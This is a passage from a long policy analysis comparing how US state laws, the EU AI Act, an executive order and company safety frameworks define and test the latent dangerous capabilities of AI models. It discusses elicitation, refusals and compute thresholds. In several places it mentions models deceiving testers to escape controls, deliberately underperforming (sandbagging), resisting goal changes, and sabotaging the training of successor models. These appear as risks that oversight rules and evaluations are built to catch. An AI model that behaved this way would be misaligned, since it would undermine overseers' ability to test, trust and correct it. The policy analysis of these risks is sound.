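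Like SB 1047, SB 53 shifted its focus from capability to harm. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection adopted amendments that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and to document their response. By September the drafters had merged the separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk and dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030. The remaining requirement is that developers publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results, which they may redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

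The reporting rules also depend on harm. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. But weights can contain a complete set of suppressed abilities, and the danger begins when an attacker copies them, possibly long before anyone is hurt. SB 1047's June version would have required a report within 72 hours once a theft had demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 is stricter about deception. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls if this materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is injured. The rule excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, which gives developers less reason to avoid thorough tests but keeps some early warnings out of the state's incident reports.

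How well these rules work depends on whether compliance is checked. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law binds companies to their own commitments without a systematic way to verify that they keep them, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie Endowment's guide to implementing the law, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), is more favorable. It describes a system in which companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. On capability tests, ARI's description is closer to the statute, because the provision on frameworks gives the state summaries to read but no power to run its own tests. *Trust but Verify* also concludes that California needs to strengthen its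 system for evaluating models.

They also treat several basic choices as still open in November 2026, including which companies the policy should apply to and how detailed the frameworks should be. The level of detail is decisive for latent capability, because outsiders need to know how a model was tested to judge whether a low score is evidence that it lacks the capability. They could judge this from "we fine-tune a helpful-only model on 300 worked protocols" but not from "We test for biological risk", and either sentence could appear in a framework.

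California may soon change which models the law covers. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The statute requires the department to consider whether developers can know before training that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. All three criteria favor a compute threshold. Developers cannot know before training what capabilities can be elicited from a model, and measuring them afterwards is complicated and hard for outsiders to repeat. The criteria therefore make a switch to a capability threshold unlikely, even if the department thinks capability is a better measure of danger.

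Newsom has returned to ideas from the bill he vetoed. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reported in September on an order that revived a "kill switch" for dangerous models. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the resulting recommendations on November 18. They would have the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards, and would require independent testing through training, development and deployment. Testing during training could reach a model before its developer had added refusals or filters, so it could reveal abilities that a test of the finished product would miss. Newsom has also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors. The wider recommendations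 are not law, but Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January 2027.

New York started with a stricter bill but ended up with nearly the same rules as SB 53. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, required large developers to describe in detail how they tested for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The tests had to cover whether someone could modify the model, run it with more computing power or combine it with other software in ways that raised the risk. These are all forms of elicitation, though the bill did not use that word or specify how hard testers should try.

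Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the original article. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that developers no longer have a duty to detail testing procedures and must instead publish a framework describing how they handle "catastrophic risk" thresholds. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that the compute and revenue limits now match California's. As in California, the company sets the capability threshold, and the duty to publish a framework does not include a standard for elicitation.

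The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. In *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026), Ward reports that large developers must register by that date and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17. New York will have dedicated staff, but in disputes about capability they will mostly be comparing a company's conduct with the company's own document. Illinois has also enacted a law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). Bailey defends this approach because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to keep specific fine-tuning methods out of a statute, but a weaker reason to omit any general duty to test without safeguards, since such a duty would remain meaningful as methods changed.

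### High-impact capabilities in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers and officials are to evaluate this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training compute passes a stated threshold. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also place a model below that threshold in the class.

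This definition of capability is unusual because it doesn't refer to any particular danger. A model qualifies by being close to the best in the world, whether its strength is virology or contract law. The threshold also rises over time, so a model that was among the most advanced in 2024 may be far behind by 2027, even though its weights are the same and it can explain a synthesis as well as before. A small specialist model could be very dangerous in one field and still fall well short of the most advanced general models.

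Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how many business customers and other users the model has. When it looks at benchmarks, the Commission may consider which tasks the model can do without additional training, how well it can adapt to new tasks, and what tools it can use. The annex mixes several of the candidate triggers. Ability without further training is close to what a tester sees in an unmodified model, adaptability concerns what someone could get out of it with effort, and the number of users has nothing to do with capability.

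These rules give a developer no obvious way to escape coverage by suppressing an ability. Refusal training does not reduce the compute already spent, so the presumption stays in place. A developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. But Recital 110, part of the text that guides interpretation of the Act, lists the potential to remove guardrails among the factors that influence systemic risk, so an argument that relied on easily removed refusals would be weak.

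Article 55 requires companies to evaluate models in this class with state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing. They must also reduce the risks and protect the model against theft. Further detail on how hard testers must try is not in the Act but in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while other companies must do so in another way.

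Appendix 3.2 of that chapter commits signatories to elicitation techniques that minimize the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for example by underperforming on purpose. The appendix mentions prompting, fine-tuning, and adjusting computing time, tools and the software around the model. At a minimum, the testers' efforts must match what the misuse actors relevant to the risk could realistically achieve and how customers are expected to use the model.

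If capability is defined as the best score within a budget *e*, the Code sets *e* by reference to an adversary. This makes its trigger more nearly complete than those in the American texts. If the threat is a lone amateur using a chat window, testers must do at least as well with jailbreaks as that amateur would. If a company plans to publish the weights, realistic attackers can fine-tune the model, so testers must fine-tune it too. The same standard can therefore require different amounts of work for open and closed releases of the same model.

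The weak point is that the company first chooses which adversaries to consider. A company that leaves state-backed thieves out of its scenarios can justify much lighter testing than one that includes them. The Code reduces this problem by requiring a safety margin between the assessed risk and the level the company is willing to accept. The margin must allow for under-elicitation, improvements in the model's abilities after the assessment, and possible circumvention of the safeguards. The Code also provides for giving outside evaluators, in some circumstances, the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only version. These provisions still leave much to judgment, since there is no agreed way to calculate how large the margin should be.

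The Code separates capabilities from propensities, which are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. Examples include tendencies to pursue goals against the developer's intentions, resist having its goals changed, or break the law. A trained refusal is also a propensity, because the model tends not to help with weapons although it may be able to. The chapter requires companies to define levels of risk in terms of capabilities, and lets them add propensities and other measures. So a model's tendency to refuse does not by itself remove it from a risk level defined by capability.

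Refusals can count later as one of the safeguards, when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Code expects safeguards to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking and fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. Refusals that work well in an app may justify a closed release but provide almost no protection in an open one.

Propensities matter in their own right when the concern is loss of control rather than misuse. A person who wants a weapon will try to overcome a model's reluctance, so testers should measure what the model can do without it. A model that acts on its own may do so without anyone pushing it, and its propensities then help determine whether it uses a dangerous ability at all. A legal text that treated every refusal as irrelevant would handle misuse properly but discard useful evidence about loss of control. However, propensities observed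 in a test are informative only if the model behaves the same way outside it, which is why the appendix addresses deception together with under-elicitation.

The Commission's AI Office supervises these rules. The duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. It may request access through a programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,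 whichever is higher.

For latent capability, the power to evaluate is the most important of these. An official with access only to the public interface will meet the same refusals and filters as a customer. The Act's wording on technical means seems broad enough to cover fine-tuning access or a version without refusals, but it names neither, and a company could contest such a request. California's framework provision contains no comparable power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that European rules cover a wider range of models, risks and harms than those of any US state.

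### A classified benchmark

The newest American federal text, Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, uses capability to determine which models it covers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to determine, from an AI system's cyber capabilities, whether the system is a "covered frontier model". Participation is voluntary, and developers of covered models are asked to give the government up to 30 days to examine them before release to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

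The order does not define "covered frontier model." It gave the National Security Agency and other bodies until August 1 to develop the benchmark and the voluntary arrangements. Because the benchmark is classified and the threshold is unpublished, outsiders know little about the trigger except that it is some measure of hacking ability.

The public cannot know whether safeguards count in determining whether a model is covered. The answer could change the test results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared the same weights. An older model answered flagged requests to the public Fable 5, so testers using Fable 5 might record the older model's ability, while testers using Mythos 5 would record the newer model's. The Congressional Research Service's summary does not settle this, because it refers to an "AI system" qualifying as a covered "model", and a system normally includes its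 filters while a model does not.

It is equally unclear how much effort goes into producing the score. Officials could prompt a model a few times, or give it a full set of hacking tools and many attempts. The Naptime project showed with GPT-4 Turbo that better tools can raise the same model's score many times over, so whether a model meets a fixed threshold could depend on the testers' tools. The published description does not establish that the security agency tests thoroughly and looks for capabilities that the safeguards suppress, though that is a reasonable guess because the agency is interested in what a capable attacker could do.

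Some secrecy is justified, because developers could train models to do well or badly on public tests, and the tasks might guide attackers. But the government could publish the testing conditions, such as whether filters were on and whether testers could fine-tune the model, without revealing the tasks. Developers would then have a better idea of when to come forward, and Congress could judge whether the threshold was consistent across companies.

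The Congressional Research Service notes that even with a good benchmark, major developers might decline to participate, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The order does not require a company to do anything if its model scores high. The administration has separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, but it did not need the voluntary framework to do so.

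### The definitions compared

| Text | Trigger | Elicitation effort assumed | Do safeguards count in the developer's favor? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | What people could elicit, with compute as the interim test for reporting | "Easy" modification, with no budget | No | No force since January 2025 |
| SB 1047, March 2024 version | Compute for coverage, then what people could elicit | Fine-tuning and modification by outside experts, with no budget | Not in defining the capability, but yes in deciding on release | Never law |
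| SB 1047, final version | Compute for coverage, then risk of critical harm | Post-training modifications, with no general standard of effort | Yes, to the extent that they reduce the risk, including from modified copies | Never law, after a veto in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | Compute for coverage, then the developer's own capability thresholds | None specified | Mostly for the developer to decide | In force since January 2026 |
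| RAISE Act, as amended | Compute for coverage, then the developer's own capability thresholds | None specified | Mostly for the developer to decide | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Capabilities matching the most advanced models, presumed from compute | Adversarial testing, at no stated level | Hardly at all for coverage, but yes in managing risk | In force, with Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
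| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Capability-based risk levels, with propensities as an optional addition | At least that of the relevant misuse actors | Not in measuring capability, but yes in judging the remaining risk if they are robust | Voluntary, and usable to show compliance with the Act |
| Executive Order 14409 | Performance on a classified cyber benchmark | Not public | Not public | In force, with voluntary participation |

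## Company documents: how frontier safety frameworks define and test capability

California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but the companies choose the capability thresholds. Whether a suppressed ability counts under those states' laws therefore depends largely on company documents. Developers were writing these frameworks before any law required them. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and in May 2024 Google DeepMind became the third leading developer to adopt one, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis.

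Some developers now write a document for regulators in addition to their voluntary safety framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how it meets California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. In a dispute over testing, a state may find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

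### What crosses a threshold

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 8 has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and well-trained staff could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred.

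The policy suggests comparing this with what the team could do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because this baseline for marginal uplift is fixed, a model stays above the threshold even if another company releases one that helps just as much. A baseline of currently available tools would rise with every release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, concentrates on three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder reports that OpenAI counts a capability among these risks only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. The company puts threats it understands less well in a separate research category. The requirement that a risk be measurable is hard to apply to latent capabilities, because nobody can measure an ability that nobody yet knows how to elicit.

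A company can also treat a threshold as crossed before anyone has demonstrated the capability. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model the company had not yet released. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), since superseded, made this a general rule. If the company could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. This rule is appropriate because a model's failure on a test does not establish an upper bound on what it can do, and it puts the burden of that uncertainty on the developer.

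One of Anthropic's current thresholds depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It covers AI systems that have at least a moderate capacity for subterfuge and for acting on their own, and that an organization relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets. The concern is that such a system might sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors. Two copies of the same weights could fall on different sides of this threshold if one sat unused on a server while the other wrote much of a company's code. For this threshold, a developer can also consider evidence about the model's propensities, such as a tendency not to deceive people.

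### Capability first, safeguards second

For misuse, companies usually establish what the model can do and then assess whether the protections are good enough. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, sets capability levels according to the risks a model could pose without added mitigations. OpenAI prepares one report on capabilities and another on safeguards, and uses both to decide whether to release a model. Anthropic's 2025 policy put the two assessments in separate chapters, each with its own criteria.

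The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' frameworks follow the same order. Developers first name the capabilities that would be intolerable without sufficient safeguards, then test for them. Some frameworks list the protections required for each capability. Others call for a second assessment of the overall risk with the protections in place. Under either approach, the chemistry model that refuses every question still has the capability, and the developer can use its refusals only to argue for releasing it.

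In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1, the version with more permissive safeguards, had CB-1 capability but, with some uncertainty, fell short of CB-2. It then released Fable 5.1, the same model, to the public with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. The filters on Fable did not lower the rating. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says strong safeguards allowed it to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone.

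When a company judges a new model by comparison with an old one, it does not always assess capability before safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to make the comparison. A developer can show that the new model is weaker than one already considered safe without safeguards. This argument concerns only capability. Or the developer can show that the new model is about as capable as one that particular safeguards made safe, and promise to use the same safeguards again. This second argument assesses capability and safeguards together, and it is only as reliable as the earlier judgment of the safeguards.

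Security requirements show most clearly why suppressing a capability does not change a model's status. Anthropic's 2025 policy restricted storing a dangerous model as well as deploying it. If the company could not protect the weights well enough, even with interim measures, it had to delete them. Filters on the public product did not remove this duty, because a thief would take the weights without the filters. For deployment, the permitted interim measures included substituting a less capable model in a particular subject, much as Fable 5 later did with flagged requests.

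Google DeepMind's April update also tightened the protection of weights. The outside analysis of version 3.1 describes a new standard for misuse risks that adds defenses against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers. It praises that change but criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's internal judgment.

Anthropic promises less in its current policy than in the previous one. For CB-1 models, it will maintain classifiers, access controls, searches for jailbreaks and security measures. It also recommends a tougher standard for the whole industry, under which a developer must argue convincingly that neither use of its products nor theft of its weights makes catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard for CB-1 models but does not guarantee it, and does not commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. It reasons that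 if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the two assessments become one. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that its tests of safeguards might be impossible to pass if a company released the weights, because fine-tuning so easily removes the protections. The developer would then have to show that the model lacked the dangerous ability, and testing with prompts alone is not enough to show that. The Frontier Model Forum allows a developer to argue that the main obstacles facing a weapon maker would remain even if the model were widely shared. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama 4 models, is among the companies whose frameworks the Forum lists.

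### The disappearing test rules

A threshold based on latent capability needs rules about how much effort testers must put into eliciting that capability. Anthropic's policy once had unusually specific rules. Its first version, from 2023, referred to using 1 percent of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer in scale between the tested model and the danger level. The 1 percent figure was a rare attempt to quantify elicitation effort.

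In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these figures with a requirement to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how much further research might improve a model's results. It argued that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet say how large the buffer should be. The new wording was arguably better for judging misuse, because 1 percent of a model's compute may be far more than an amateur could use if the model is huge, or far less than a state could use if it is small.

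To match what adversaries could do, the 2025 version required testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft were possible, and therefore to test models without the safety training that could hide an ability. At a minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also had to consider any further fine-tuning, software and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain. The policy called for retesting after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or after six months of improvements in elicitation.

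Anthropic removed those rules when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) still listed the July revision, version 3.4, as current on December 2.

| Question | Anthropic's policy of May 2025 | Anthropic's policy since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which version of the model do testers use? | One without safety training that could hide abilities | Not specified |
| Must they fine-tune it? | Yes, at a basic level, and they must consider what attackers could add | Not specified |
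| What margin do they leave? | Room for later modification or theft, with informal forecasts | Not specified |
| What if they cannot rule the capability out? | The company treats the threshold as crossed | No general rule |
| What follows from crossing it? | Required safeguards, or limits on deployment and further training | Planned protections, a published risk analysis, and industry-wide recommendations without a unilateral commitment |

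Instead of test rules, Anthropic's current policy requires the company to publish Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report covers the evidence about a model's capabilities, the protections in place and the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether the company believes it has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

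Anthropic's practice has not obviously weakened, since the company built a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its biology tests. But its policy does not require it to do the same for its next model. Anthropic's argument against fixed methods justifies dropping the 1 percent rule better than it justifies dropping the general requirement to test without safety training.

### How testers look for a capability

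The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of capability assessment. The one that takes the fewest resources compares a new model with older ones on standard tests. Suppression can distort this comparison because a new model that refuses more often may look less capable than its predecessor. The Forum advises testers to check whether a low score reflects refusals or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

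Developers can also measure how well a model predicts text on a scientific subject during training. A model that accurately predicts the next word in virology papers has probably learned some virology. Developers can run this test before any refusal training that could mask the result. But a model that predicts a paper's wording well may still be unable to plan an experiment.

In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a step that stops most people from causing the harm, and testers check whether the model can help with it. If novices lack laboratory skill, for example, testers check whether the model can supply it. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless imitation of much of the whole process, some with the model's help and some without. The difference between the groups measures marginal uplift. To learn what the weights could contribute, researchers would need to give the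 novices a helpful-only version of the model, because a study using the public version would mostly show how well the safeguards worked.

The UK's AI Security Institute has a more detailed procedure for the elicitation itself, a checklist that its staff developed over two months so that different teams would work in comparable ways. Testers following it would go through roughly these steps:

1. Set a baseline, meaning the model's performance before any special effort, so that there is something to measure an improvement against.
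2. Decide what type of analysis the experiment calls for, and run a small pilot.
3. Separate the material used to develop the technique from the final test questions, check how the two differ, and make sure that no answers leak from one to the other.
4. Look for gross failures, such as a model that misuses a tool, and fix them.
5. Provide suitable tools and work through the prompting techniques that might help, including asking the model to reason in steps.
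6. Record the results in a standard format, including techniques that did not work.

The third step helps testers avoid confusing elicitation with teaching. The sixth step makes a negative result more informative, because readers can see what the testers tried before concluding that the model could not do the task.

The institute also uses elicitation to model attackers with different levels of subject knowledge, AI skill and computing resources. One experiment can show what a novice could get from a model, and another what a well-equipped group could. The results resemble the rows of the invented table earlier, with a score for each level of effort. The institute concedes that parts of the work remain a craft and that methods often transfer poorly between models, so two competent teams could still get different scores.

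### What developers report doing

For its Winter 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, compared the elicitation that eight developers had each reported for one of their leading models. It set these reports beside the EU Code's duty to minimize under-elicitation. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba was "Not Mentioned".

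The five companies may have done work that they did not report, so the comparison does not prove that they tested badly. But outsiders had no basis for treating a reassuring result from them as evidence that an ability was absent. The lack of reporting was more serious for three of the five models, Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Z.ai's GLM-4.6, because their weights could be downloaded.

Of the other three companies, Anthropic described using helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with tools and prompts revised after studying failures. OpenAI reported helpful-only versions of GPT-5 but did not say which tests used them. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the comparison lists tools, supporting software and repeated attempts, but neither a helpful-only version nor fine-tuning. None of the three entries mentions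 fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task itself, the method best suited to undoing a narrow habit of giving wrong answers.

The number of attempts varied widely too. Anthropic reported results from five attempts on long virology questions, OpenAI used twelve on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50 in its cybersecurity tests. The model in the earlier example, which succeeds once in every 100 tries, would reveal its ability about 5 percent of the time with five attempts, about 11 percent with twelve, and about 40 percent with 50. The companies tested different skills, so these figures do not rank them, but a report that "the model failed" is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

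In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had fallen short of its own rules. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers, and in one subject its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began tracking such gaps. It could recognize these as failures because the policy set an explicit standard, whereas a similar lapse under the 2026 version would be harder to call a breach.

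More recent system cards describe safeguards more fully, and some of the safety margin is now in those safeguards. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was better at hacking than earlier models. Its classifiers still block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. This kind of margin protects against misuse through prompts to the public product, but it doesn't correct a capability test that underestimated the model or prevent misuse of stolen weights.

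### A threshold met by expectation

All the triggers so far concern an ability that an existing model has, whether or not the model shows it. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold because of models it had not yet built. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the statement from an amendment to the company's S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based its conclusion on how fast it was progressing overall and on the models it expected to build, not on anything it had observed in current ones.

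The threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. A company can meet it with a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also meet it if the pace of progress doubles, which the policy defines as two years of progress at the baseline rate happening in one year. If effective compute normally grew ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean growth of about 81-fold (nine times nine). Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still faster progress.

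The policy applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" such a doubling, so the statement fits the text. One day earlier, the system card for Mythos 5.2 had reported that Anthropic did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two positions are compatible because the system card assessed a model, while the statement concerned where the company's research is heading. Fine-tuning Mythos 5.2 could not show whether the forecast is right. Refusal training is also irrelevant, because the forecast depends on how fast the company's own researchers can work with the models available to them internally.

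There is a good case for counting expectations, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. Anthropic disclosed in an earlier amendment that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. A rule that required proof could take effect too late to protect anyone. But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check than test results. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when.

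Even the acceleration that had already happened was hard to judge. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the increase at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not.

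With an estimate that close to two, the exact definition of the threshold can decide the outcome. Anthropic had revised that definition on July 8. Under the new wording, the company does not meet the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Anthropic said the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has been hard to define. The explanation is reasonable, and the company published the change, but the revision also shows how much control a developer has when it writes the test, holds the data and judges the result.

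Outside review helps only partly. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore cannot reproduce much of METR's reasoning.

The consequences of the November statement are also unsettled. At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development, and Risk Reports that an outside expert reviews. A separate rule requires a full external review when a heavily redacted report covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic has declared the threshold met but maintains that its newest released model has not met it, so it is debatable whether that rule applies to any of its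 current models. In the filing, Anthropic says only that it is still evaluating the implications.

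## Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Most frontier AI laws use training compute to decide which developers they cover. Lawmakers chose it because a developer can calculate it before a model exists, and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds that large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, which regulators can track, and that a high threshold puts the burden on a few wealthy companies instead of on users and small firms.

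The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a standard approximation for dense language models, which use all their weights on every piece of text:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the compute in FLOP, *P* is the number of weights, and *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of words that a model processes. Each token takes about two operations per weight to process, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Suppose a company plans a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, roughly the amount that Caputo says leading models used. The total is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company can calculate this before it starts training, and the Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30 percent.

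Suppressing an ability cannot lower a model's total training compute. Refusal training and unlearning raise the total slightly, because they are further training, and an outside filter leaves it unchanged. This is the main advantage of a trigger based on compute over one based on tests, since a model can fail a test of an ability it has by refusing to answer.

### The thresholds in use

The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶, according to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026). Executive Order 14110 also used 10²⁶, and it had a second threshold for data centers capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the order lowered the training threshold to 10²³. This lower threshold took some account of subject matter,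 but it would not have applied to a general model that had learned virology from ordinary text.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | An indication that the model is general-purpose, with duties on documentation and copyright | In use, but not binding |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed systemic risk, with duties to notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents and secure the model | In force |
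| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for biological-sequence models | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency and incident reporting, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | In force |
| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | Duties close to California's | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

Compute thresholds also appear outside safety law. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites the US rules on outbound investment, which restrict American funding of some Chinese AI development.

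Fixed thresholds cover more models as training runs grow. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November to a proposed safety cutoff at the European figure of 10²⁵ FLOP, arguing that it would burden smaller developers. Leading models now use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times as much. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) also warns that a broad definition subjects relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation. Raising the thresholds would reduce that burden, but it would also exempt older models even though their weights would still hold the same hazardous knowledge.

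### Rebutting the European presumption

A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. The guidelines, which set out how the Commission will enforce the Act but do not bind the courts, describe two ways to argue this.

The provider can try to show that its model does not match the capabilities of the most advanced models. It should submit benchmark results or forecasts, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe anything else that affects capability, including how it selected and processed its training data. This evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. A provider whose model used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore has a better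 chance of rebutting the presumption than one whose model used 10²⁷, regardless of how much information about nerve agents either model's weights contain.

Alternatively, the provider can accept that the model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. The European Commission does not consider mitigations, whether in place or planned, suitable grounds for removing a model from the systemic-risk class.

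Filtered training data is a harder case. Under the first argument, filtering is relevant evidence only if it has made the model less capable overall. A model that leads in mathematics and programming still matches the most advanced models even if its training data included no virology papers. Under the second argument, the provider could say that missing knowledge is a property of the model and not a mitigation. The guidelines do not settle this, but the EU's Code of Practice gives filtering training data as an example of a safety mitigation, so the Commission would have a reason to reject that. Even if the Commission accepted the claim for biology, the provider would still be responsible for other systemic risks, such as cyberattacks.

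The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially, which would presumably include training the filtered subject back into the model. Caputo expects the threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because an AI Office with limited staff needs a clear cutoff. California's SB 53 has no comparable procedure, so a general model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a frontier model regardless of its capabilities.

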